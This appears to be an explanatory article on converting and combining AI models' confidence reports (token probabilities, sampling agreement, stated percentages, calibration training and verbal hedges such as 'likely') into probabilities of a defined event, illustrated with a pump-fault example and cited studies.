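# Combining uncertainty reports from AI models that express confidence in different formats

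## What an uncertainty report says, and when two reports can be combined

An uncertainty report is any output of an AI model, or measurement of its outputs, that people or software use as evidence of how sure the model is. It may be a word, a percentage, an interval around an estimate, or the probability that a language model assigns to its next word. An organisation that asks several models the same question often gets reports in several of these formats, but needs a single probability to act on. Research on combining these reports draws on statistics, forecasting, psychology and machine learning.

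Suppose three AI models assess the same pump in a cooling plant. The first, a language model, reads the maintenance log and writes that a fault is "likely". The second answers the question "Is the pump faulty?" and gives "yes" a token probability of 0.90, which means it would output "yes" as its next word nine times in ten. The third predicts the pump's bearing temperature this afternoon and gives a 90% prediction interval of 60 to 70 °C, a range that should contain the true temperature nine times in ten.

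Converting "likely" to 0.75 and averaging it with 0.90 and 0.90 gives 0.85, which is not the probability of anything. Suppose the plant counts the pump as faulty once the bearing passes 85 °C. If the 90% interval is 60 to 70 °C, the probability of a fault is at most 10%, because any fault temperature lies outside the interval. If the 90% interval were 90 to 100 °C, the probability of a fault would be at least 90%. The average is 0.85 in either case because it uses the interval's 90% and ignores its endpoints.

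### Probability as a degree of belief

A probability of 0.8 that this pump will fail today cannot be a frequency in any simple sense, because today happens only once. It is commonly read as a degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes how philosophers and cognitive scientists model states of opinion with probability functions. Such degrees of belief must be consistent with each other. A forecaster who gives 0.7 to "fault" and 0.5 to "no fault" would accept $1.20 as a fair price for two tickets, one paying $1 if there is a fault and the other paying $1 if there is not. Only one ticket can pay, so the forecaster would lose 20 cents whatever the pump does. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that stated probabilities agree with some probability measure if and only if no set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Anyone can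 check this condition without knowing which events occurred. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) derives a test for language models from this theorem.

It is unsettled whether language models have degrees of belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that their built-in probabilities concern the next token, not the strength of a belief. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, find it plausible that the models have credences, or degrees of confidence in a proposition. But they consider the current evidence inconclusive and doubt that the usual experiments measure credences correctly.

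Two experiments have tested whether the probabilities models state behave like beliefs. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate context, for a decision about the same patient. The decision gave an observer information beyond the stated probability about whether the patient was ill, though only a little for the strongest models. The stated probability therefore did not sum up everything the model had to go on.

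Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, compared the probabilities that seven models gave directly with those calculated from their answers to component questions. For example, a model might put 0.6 on a source being careful, and put 0.9 on the source's claim if the source is careful and 0.5 if not. Its direct answer for the claim should then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were substantially inconsistent, and remained so when Potash reworded the questions.

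For someone who has to act on the numbers, the dispute about belief may matter less than it seems. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) argues that every probability is the output of some prediction method, such as a weather simulation or a doctor's look-up table, and that its usefulness depends on how well it performs on a definite set of cases.

### Measuring how good the probabilities are

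Calibration is the match between reported probabilities and observed frequencies. In Höltgen's example, if a source assigns a probability of 0.6 to each of 100 events, about 60 of them should occur. Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. A source can have one without the other. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a source which always reports its overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but does not show which answers are wrong.

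To illustrate how the standard measures work, suppose a model answers 20 questions. It reports 0.9 confidence on ten of them and gets eight right, and it reports 0.6 on the other ten and gets four right.

- Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence. The gaps here are 0.1 and 0.2, and the groups are equally large, so the ECE is 0.15.
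- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The 12 right and 8 wrong answers form 96 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 48 pairs and ties in 40, which gives 68/96, or 0.71. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.
- The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1. A report of 0.9 adds 0.01 when the answer is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. The mean over all 20 answers is 0.225, and lower is better.

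| What the model reports | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on one group, 0.6 on the other | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.225 |
| 0.8 and 0.4, the groups' actual success rates | 0 | 0.71 | 0.200 |
| 0.6 every time, the overall success rate | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |

Relabelling the two groups with their actual success rates removes the calibration error without changing the ranking. Reporting 0.6 every time also removes the calibration error, but it no longer ranks the cases, and its Brier score is worse than that of the original miscalibrated reports. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking because, as Lin and colleagues explain, it splits into a calibration term, a term for how well the source separates easy cases from hard ones, and a term for the base rate. For the original reports, these terms give 0.025 − 0.040 + 0.240 = 0.225.

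ECE depends on how answers are grouped. Suppose the model had reported 0.9 on ten answers and 0.5 on ten others, with seven right in each group. If the groups are kept separate, ECE is 0.2. If they are combined, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so ECE is 0. Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of groups can change which of two methods has the lower ECE.

Höltgen defines calibration relative to a set of cases. Predictions are calibrated on a set if they add up to the number of events that occur in it. The model just described is calibrated on all 20 answers together but not on either half. Höltgen shows that the sets that matter for decisions are those whose cases carry the same gains and losses. If predictions are calibrated on each of those sets, the policy with the higher expected total net gain also has the higher actual total. An overseer would therefore want to check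 calibration on the costly alarms separately.

Log-odds are a scale for expressing probabilities, not a score. The log-odds of p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 at 0.5, about 2.2 at 0.9 and about 4.6 at 0.99. The scale stretches the extremes, so a move from 1% to 2% counts as much as one from 33% to 50%, as Potash notes. Each is a step of about 0.7. Independent evidence adds on this scale. If the starting probability is 0.5 and each of two independent findings would alone raise it to 0.9, the log-odds sum to 4.4, a probability of 0.988, whereas averaging the two probabilities would give 0.9.

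### The target event

None of these measures means anything until someone has fixed the target event, the yes-or-no claim that the probability is about. In Höltgen's example, even a forecast of rain leaves open how much water counts as rain and over what area. "The pump is faulty" is even vaguer. A usable target event would be "the bearing of pump 4 passes 85 °C between noon and 6 p.m. today".

Two reports can be combined only once both are probabilities of the same event. If "likely" refers to a fault this month and 0.90 refers to a fault this afternoon, both reports may be sound, but their average doesn't estimate the probability of a fault in either period.

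The mismatch is easy to overlook when a model works in steps. Lin and colleagues imagine an AI agent, a model that carries out a task through successive actions, whose two steps each succeed half the time. If one coin toss decides both steps and both succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the task never succeeds. In both cases, a confidence of 0.5 in each step is calibrated, but multiplying the two confidences gives 0.25, which is the wrong probability for the task.

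In *Position*, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) recommend defining the event at the level of the task and treating every message from a model as evidence about it. In their software example, the event is that the code passes all tests. A draft, a retrieved example and a warning from a safety checker are all evidence about that event, and the system learns from past outcomes how much weight to give each. They caution that token probabilities can be sharply peaked while the task's outcome remains uncertain.

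*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a clinical example in which the probability of a phrase differs from the probability of the patient state it expresses. A model assigns 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation". When the prompt is reworded with the same information, it assigns 0.20 and 0.40. Both phrases express the same patient state, and their probabilities sum to 0.60 under either prompt. That sum is still only the probability of certain wordings. A correction fitted on past cases might convert it to 0.51 for the state itself.

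Two reports must concern the same event to be combined, but that is not enough, because they may use different scales. Stated percentages, token-based scores and the agreement among repeated answers can differ in this way even when they all concern whether the same response is correct. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) treats them as not directly comparable and combines them with a model fitted on cases with known outcomes.

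### Four statements that look alike

Much confusion comes from four kinds of statement that use similar numbers:

- The probability of an event: "The probability that the bearing passes 85 °C is 0.2."
- The probability that an answer is correct: "I am 80% sure that my answer, no, is right."
- A prediction interval for a quantity: "With 90% probability the temperature will be between 70 and 88 °C."
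- A probability range: "The probability that the bearing passes 85 °C is between 0.1 and 0.4."

The ends of the prediction interval are temperatures, while the ends of the probability range are probabilities. A single thermometer reading shows whether the interval contained the true temperature, but a single outcome can't fall inside or outside a range from 0.1 to 0.4, because an outcome is not a probability. In the simplest interpretation, given in *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), the ends of a range are bounds on a collection of precise probabilities. For example, if someone draws a die from a bag of differently loaded dice without knowing which one it is, the range for rolling a six runs from the lowest probability among the dice to the highest.

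When a question has only two answers, the probability that the chosen answer is correct converts exactly into the probability of an event. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, write c for the confidence in the chosen answer. The probability of "yes" is then c if the model answered "yes" and 1 − c if it answered "no", so "80% sure my answer is no" becomes 20% for the event. Averaging reports without converting them can reverse a conclusion. If one model answers "no" at 0.95 and another answers "yes" at 0.55, the raw numbers average 0.75, while the converted ones, 0.05 and 0.55, average 0.30.

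Sun and colleagues also ran into the problem of direction when they broke a sentence-comparison task into ten sub-questions, had language models score each one, and averaged the scores. For some sub-questions, a high score was evidence against the class they wanted to detect. The average reached 0.462 on the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of ranking. Random ordering would have scored at least 0.62, the lowest share of positive cases in their datasets. A regression that learned a sign and a weight for each sub-question reached 0.912. Aligning the signs by hand before averaging raised the score only to 0.82, so direction explained only part of the gap.

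The conversion doesn't work when there are more than two possible answers. Papamarkou and colleagues give the example of a computer outage that might come from a memory leak, a race condition (a bug in the timing of parallel processes) or a change in an outside service. If a model assigns 80% probability to a race condition, 20% is left for everything else, so the probability of a memory leak could be anything from 0 to 20%.

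The top answer alone also does not show how close the runner-up is. Dixon contrasts the distributions (0.51, 0.48, 0.01) and (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), which favour the same state. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction between confidence in one answer, such as Paris for the capital of France, and uncertainty, which depends on the whole distribution over Paris, Toulouse, Lyon and other cities. The remedy is to ask each model about the target event itself or to obtain its probabilities for all the answers.

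### How a report changes meaning on its way through a system

A number can also lose its meaning when one component passes it unchanged to another. In *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose describing an uncertainty signal, their term for an uncertainty report, by six items: the signal itself, what it is about, how someone uses it, where it is recorded, whose uncertainty it expresses, and who consumes it. They write this as ⟨s, o, d, r, (a, c)⟩.

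Their worked example is an assistant that answers staff questions about company policy. An employee asks whether the company can buy a laptop for a contractor as an exception under the travel budget policy, and the system retrieves policy passages that contain little about contractors.

| Signal | About | Use | Place | Whose uncertainty | Consumer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal confidence | The draft answer | Steering the next step | Inside the model | Model | Model |
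| Score for the draft | The draft answer | Steering the next step | System records | Model | Surrounding system |
| Warning that policy coverage looks incomplete | Whether there is enough information to decide | Informing a person | Screen | System | Employee |
| Note that contractor questions often need escalation | Operating conditions | Evidence for oversight | Audit record | System | Auditor |

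The score and the warning differ in every entry in the row. Suppose the draft reads "No, you cannot approve this" and has a score of 0.85. If that score is a calibrated probability that the draft is correct, the probability that the rules permit the purchase is 0.15. The warning about coverage gives neither probability, because it describes the evidence rather than whether the rules permit the purchase.

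Xia and colleagues distinguish three ways such hand-offs go wrong. In object drift, a consumer reads uncertainty about one thing as uncertainty about another, for instance by logging the 0.85 as the chance that the purchase is allowed. In semantic drift, content is lost in translation, as when one component rounds 0.85 to "high confidence" and the next reads that phrase as 0.95. Role mismatch occurs when a score introduced to sort drafts for review later becomes the only basis for choosing which drafts go out.

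Better calibration at the source would not fix any of these problems, because the original number may already have been well calibrated. Xia and colleagues want the interface between components to include the signal's object and intended use along with the signal itself. If a log records only "0.85", there is no way to tell later whether to enter 0.85 or 0.15 when pooling.

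## Token probabilities, repeated sampling and stated percentages

A confidence of 0.85 in a log may be the probability that a language model assigned to the tokens of its answer, the share of repeated answers that agreed, or a percentage that the model wrote when asked how sure it was. These numbers come from different procedures and can be wrong in different ways.

### Token probabilities for one-word answers

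A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or word piece. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the model assessing the pump gives "yes" a logit of 3.6, "no" 0.9 and "possibly" 0.5, with every other token far below. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers the probability of "yes" to 0.68 without changing the logits.

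"Possibly" is neither "yes" nor "no", so people usually leave it out and normalise over the other two answers: 0.90/(0.90 + 0.06) = 0.94. The log-odds are 2.7, which is the difference between the logits of "yes" and "no". Normalising discards the total probability the model gave to these two answers. A model with 0.09 on "yes" and 0.006 on "no" also gets 0.94, even though it would usually have written something else.

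*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested token probabilities on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The questions were multiple-choice with lettered options, so that each answer was a single token. The largest models' probabilities were well calibrated, and examples in the prompt improved calibration further. But replacing one option with "none of the above" significantly reduced both accuracy and calibration. Models trained on human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, also looked miscalibrated until the researchers adjusted the temperature.

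### Longer answers and paraphrases

The probability of a multi-token answer is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it, so it shrinks with length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a four-token answer has a probability of 0.66 and an eight-token answer 0.43, even if they mean the same thing. Length normalisation replaces the product with the geometric mean, (p₁ × … × p_L)^(1/L) for an answer of L tokens, which is 0.9 for both.

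Unlike the product of the token probabilities, their geometric mean is not the probability of any event, and it can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. In a ten-token sentence where the year has a probability of 0.30 and the other nine tokens have 0.99 each, the product is 0.27 but the geometric mean is 0.88. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, also tried the minimum token probability, which would be 0.30 here. With Gemini 1.0 Pro, an older model, the minimum did very well on one set of factual questions and poorly on school maths problems. The score also depends on which tokens it covers. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) points out that these can be the model's reasoning, its final answer or both.

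None of these formulas accounts for a claim's probability being split among its paraphrases, as in Dixon's clinical example. In an example from Kadavath and colleagues, a model could be certain who the first US president was and still split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Adding up the variants' probabilities works when there are only a few variants, but Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) note in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that a complex claim has too many to list.

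Kadavath and colleagues avoided this problem by having the model judge its own answer. The model first writes an answer, then sees the question and answer in a new prompt and judges whether the answer is true or false. The probability of "true", which they call P(True), covers the answer's meaning however the model worded it. P(True) distinguished right from wrong answers on trivia, arithmetic and programming tasks. It was well calibrated when the prompt contained examples, but less so without them. Judging was hard partly because models tended to find their own answers plausible. Showing the model several of its other attempts first could improve its judgement significantly.

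### Why an answer token looks certain after written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which changes what the answer's token probability measures. If the reasoning ends with "so the pump is faulty", the probability of "yes" as the answer will be close to 1, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

The answer token's probability is P(answer | x, r), where x is the question and r is the reasoning. An overseer would rather know P(answer | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) P(answer | x, r), the average over all the reasoning the model might have written. Suppose the reasoning concludes "faulty" in six runs out of ten and "not faulty" in the other four, and the model then gives the matching answer, "yes" or "no", with probability 0.99. The average probability of "yes" is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60, but the token probability from any single run is 0.99 for the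 answer that run reached.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested this explanation on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In 3,900 answers from Qwen3-VL-8B where the reasoning mentioned the final answer, they masked every mention and recomputed the probability of the same answer. They measured ranking with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one.

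The ratio was 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. Masking mentions of the answer in the reasoning raised it to 0.475, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The final answers were identical in all three conditions with reasoning, so mentions of the answer must account for most of the loss. The length of the reasoning does not explain the loss, because longer reasoning went with lower confidence. The test was less conclusive on visual maths problems, where random masking itself damaged the ranking.

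Text-only models show similar patterns. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that in most cases a single sentence of reasoning moved the model from no settled answer to its final one. Gemma-4-26B often reached that sentence after 13–23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), confidence scores based on token probabilities stayed above 0.8 whether or not the answer was right. A token probability of 0.99 after reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looks.

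### Repeated sampling

Repeated sampling directly estimates the average over different lines of reasoning. Someone asks the model the same question several times, at a temperature above zero so the answers can vary, and counts how often each answer appears. The agreement share is the fraction of runs that give the most common answer.

Suppose a model explains in ten separate runs why pump 4 is vibrating. It answers "worn bearing" three times, "the bearing is worn" twice, "bearing wear" once, "misaligned shaft" three times and "air in the inlet" once. The top share is 0.3 if only identical wording counts as agreement, but grouping answers by meaning gives the worn bearing 0.6, the misaligned shaft 0.3 and air in the inlet 0.1.

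Semantic entropy summarises the whole spread of answers as H = −Σ P(C) ln P(C), where P(C) is the share of answers with meaning C. Here H is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten differed in meaning. Bouchard and Chauhan rescale it to a confidence score, 1 − H/ln 10, which is 0.61 here and would be 0.35 if each wording counted as a separate answer. Their software groups two answers together if a model judges that each follows from the other.

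Entropy also depends on how the minority answers are distributed. If the other four runs had all blamed the shaft, the agreement share would still be 0.6, but H would fall to 0.67. If they had named four different causes, H would rise to 1.23.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often a model gives a particular answer. If the answer's long-run share is 0.6, its share in ten runs will typically be off by about 0.15. A lower temperature makes the answers more alike, so shares from different temperatures are not directly comparable.

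Agreement measures how repeatable an answer is, so a model that makes the same mistake every time scores 1.0. Disagreement may come from an ambiguous question or from the model's mistakes. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, asked a model who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some answers named Robert Borden and others Arthur Meighen, because the office changed hands that July. Adding a date to the question would settle it. In another case, ten answers split five to five over the sequence of energy changes in a flashlight, because some of them missed that a battery stores chemical energy.

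### How many samples are worth paying for

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured how uncertainty estimates change with the number of runs. They gave 17 sets of questions to three open models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. For each question they generated ten complete runs, each with an answer and a stated confidence. They then repeatedly drew a few of the ten runs and calculated three scores: the average stated confidence of the runs that gave the majority answer, the agreement share, and the mean of the two. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

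| Score | Runs | Maths | Science and technology | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement share | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement share | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Mean of both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Mean of both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

On average, combining agreement and stated confidence over two runs ranked answers better than using either signal alone over eight runs. This is probably partly because the agreement share of two runs can only be 0.5 or 1, so many questions get the same share, and stated confidence separates them. If two runs agree and state 0.9 and 0.8, the combined score is (1 + 0.85)/2 = 0.925. If they disagree and the random tie-break picks an answer stated at 0.9, the score is (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.70. Changing the weights made little difference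 as long as both signals counted.

The maths averages are less certain than the others because one of the three maths tasks had only 60 problems. Law was an exception to the general pattern, since with eight runs agreement reached 0.668 and stated confidence only 0.594. The combined score is not a calibrated probability, so 0.925 does not mean a 92.5% chance of being right.

### Stated percentages

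A model generates a stated percentage such as "90%" in the same way as any other text, and nothing in the procedure ensures that the answers it labels "90%" are right nine times in ten.

Prompts for stated confidence vary. One in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) requests the likelihood that an answer solves the question, allows four sentences of explanation and requires a decimal between 0 and 1 on a new line. Another, in *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026), defines 0% as a fatal flaw and 100% as absolute certainty, and requests fine-grained scores such as 87 or 23. Del and colleagues compared six methods and found that simply asking for an answer and a confidence score worked about as well as giving more detailed instructions. The worst method was a second pass that judged the reasoning by its hedging language.

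*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before reasoning, which estimates the chance that the model will solve the problem, from confidence stated afterwards, which estimates the chance that this particular answer is right. If a model solves a problem in six runs out of ten, its confidence before reasoning should be 0.6, but its confidence afterwards should ideally be higher for the correct answers than for the wrong ones.

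Without special training, models tend to use a few high, round values when stating their confidence. Scores from GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B clustered around 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 in one set of tests (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025, *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*). Gemma 4 31B gave a score of 100 more than 98% of the time on one benchmark (Kumaran, 2026, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*). Because such scores vary so little, they can hardly separate good answers from bad ones.

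Kumaran also questions what the number measures. Models answered a question, rated their confidence, and later chose whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four models that answered without reasoning, a rating on a labelled scale predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC.

This could happen even if the rating only estimated correctness, as long as the model withheld every answer rated below some cut-off. To test that possibility, Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that overlapped with calibrated token probabilities. The remainder still predicted the choice but barely predicted correctness. Stated confidence therefore seems to partly reflect how ready the model is to commit to its answer.

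Early studies disagreed about whether stated confidence is better than estimates from repeated sampling. As *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) recounts, Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated scores better calibrated than conditional probabilities estimated by sampling, while Xiong and colleagues (2024) found agreement among sampled answers better than stated confidence. Models now often reason at length before answering, and in the tests by Del and colleagues, stated confidence ranked answers better on average than agreement did with the same number of runs. Researchers have also begun to train models to state calibrated numbers.

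### Training models to state calibrated percentages

Lin, Hilton and Evans showed in 2022 that such training was possible. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction answers, each labelled with a confidence equal to GPT-3's success rate on that type of problem. They then tested it on questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 208. The stated percentages had a better Brier score (0.220) than the untrained answer-token probabilities (0.374) or a constant guess (0.341). But on multiplication and division, the percentages scored 0.155, no better than the constant guess (0.153) and worse than the token probabilities (0.104).

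More recent methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. If the reward depends only on the right answer, the stated confidence has no effect on it. One remedy is to subtract the Brier penalty:

R = z − (c − z)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which is smallest when c = p. With p = 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.36 for stating 0.95. When c = p, the expected reward is p², so the model still gains from answering correctly.

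Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, explain why this reward is often not enough. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model actually tries. In three small models, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers got high values too. Wang and colleagues derive the size of the training signal for each confidence value:

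∂J/∂ηᵢ = πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

In this formula, ηᵢ is the logit of value i, πᵢ is the probability that the model states it, uᵢ is its expected reward and J is the average reward. A value that the model rarely states gets almost no signal, however high its expected reward. If the model states 0.95 in 99% of cases, the sizes of all the signals add up to at most 0.02, even when 0.95 is far too high. When Qwen3-8B was trained with the Brier reward, its calibration error fell but its AUROC did not improve. Afterwards, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths benchmark than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

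CalibSFT adds a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. The confidence target for each response is the average of the question's success rate and that response's own outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of 50 responses are right, the success rate is 0.6, so the right responses get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The average target is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as the success rate. The method uses equal numbers of examples for each target value so that the model learns to use the whole scale. It trains on the reasoning of correct responses only, but on the confidence targets of all responses.

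Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on eight maths benchmarks, similar to the training questions, and eight benchmarks of general reasoning:

| Training | Maths AUROC | Maths ECE | General AUROC | General ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| Brier reward only | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then Brier reward | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

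CalibSFT also improved both measures with four other reinforcement-learning methods, without lowering average accuracy. But used alone, it worsened the ranking on general questions, and confidence and accuracy on those questions still differed by an average of at least 17 percentage points with each of the five methods. The full method's AUROC on maths was 0.863 when the model learned to state a two-decimal probability, and 0.796 when it learned to state "low", "medium" or "high" instead.

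### Does the training carry over?

Steyvers and colleagues studied this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B. They sampled each training question repeatedly, measured how often answers with a given share of agreement across samples were right, and used that accuracy as the confidence target. When they trained GPT-4.1-mini on the raw agreement shares instead, its calibration error was between 0.23 and 0.40, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 with the accuracy targets, because the raw shares were overconfident.

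On new questions from the three training sets, the gains were large. For school maths problems, training on that set alone raised GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC from 0.53 to 0.76 and cut its ECE from 0.75 to 0.04. On subjects outside the training data, a model trained on all three sets gained less:

| Test | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
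| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Ranking improved in every new subject, but calibration got worse on the misconceptions test. Training models to state percentages also did not make them better at picking which of two questions they were more likely to get right, and training them on that comparison did not improve their stated percentages. If both skills drew on a single internal estimate of confidence, training one should have helped the other.

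Training GPT-4.1-mini on both tasks brought its calibration error in the new subjects to between 0.13 and 0.15 and improved its ranking further. Llama did worse on comparisons after joint training than after training on comparisons alone. Developers who rely on trained percentages should therefore test them with the same kind of question and the same prompt that they will use in practice.

A model can use more distinct confidence values without providing better information. Adding a little random noise to the training targets led GPT-4.1-mini to use 81 different values on trivia questions instead of 12, with no measurable change in calibration or ranking.

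### Access and cost

| Report | Access needed | Extra cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | Token probabilities | None |
| Probability of "true" | Token probabilities | One short query |
| Agreement among K answers | Text only | K − 1 further answers, plus grouping by meaning for free text |
| Stated percentage | Text only | A few tokens or one query |
| Trained stated percentage | Fine-tuning and questions with known answers | As for a stated percentage, after the cost of training |

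Providers do not always release token probabilities. Bouchard and Chauhan could not get them for their version of GPT-3.5, and Nan and colleagues could not get them for GPT-4o. In those cases, researchers can use only repeated sampling and stated confidence.

Repeated sampling uses many tokens when models reason at length. Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens per run, so ten runs could use 600,000. The samples can be run in parallel, as Welch and colleagues note, which limits the delay but not the number of tokens. Training moves most of this computation to an earlier stage. CalibSFT needs 50 responses for each training question, but afterwards the model needs only one run to state its confidence.

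## What readers take hedges to mean

The model that called a pump fault "likely" gave no number. One way to assign one is to ask people what probability the word suggests to them. Their answer is the hedge's perceived probability. It reflects how readers interpret the word, and it can differ widely from how often the model is right when it uses the word. Measuring how often the model is right requires a record of its past answers.

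### Kent's table and later surveys

In 1951, the office of Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the CIA, warned of a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase had figures in mind from 20% to 80%. In his essay *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent proposed a table of fixed meanings. "Almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take about 6 points, "probable" 75%, give or take about 12, and "chances about even" 50%, give or take about 10. He treated "likely" as a synonym of "probable", so it would mean between 63% and 87%.

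*Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reports that later surveys of readers found some agreement with Kent's guidelines. In 1990, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz combined 20 studies covering 52 expressions. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that they found different populations broadly agreed on most words. The exception was "possible", which some people gave a number near zero and others a number near 50.

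*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 studies from 1967 to 2018 and calculated the average probability people assigned to each of 35 expressions. The averages ran from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", with "perhaps" at 50%. The average for "impossible" is above zero because nobody can answer below zero, so any higher answer raises it.

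Interpretations vary widely around these averages. For 29 of the 35 expressions, the studies differed from one another by more than chance would explain. In one survey that Vogel and colleagues cite, respondents read "likely" as anything from 50% to 95%. People agree more on how the expressions rank than on what probabilities they stand for. British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked 23 expressions in much the same order but gave them considerably different values.

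### Three official scales

Organisations that publish forecasts have tried to settle the matter by decree. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, reproduce NATO's scale for intelligence reports, and Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, describe those of the US intelligence agencies (Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The three scales define "likely" differently, so they can give the same probability different names:

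| | NATO | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of "likely" | 60–90% | 55–80% | Above 66% |
| Middle of that range | 75% | 67.5% | 83% |
| Name for 58% | Even chance | Likely | More likely than not |
| Name for 85% | Likely | Very likely | Likely |
| Name for 93% | Highly likely | Very likely | Very likely |

The IPCC's categories overlap. Its "likely" covers probabilities from 66% to 100%, so an event with a 93% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". Wintle and colleagues point out that readers may take "likely" to stop where "very likely" begins.

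The three scales' ranges for "likely" overlap only between about 66% and 80%. A language model's training data presumably includes text written under each scale, and far more text written under none. Unless the prompt specifies a scale, there is no reason to assume the model's "likely" follows any particular one.

### Readers who have the scale

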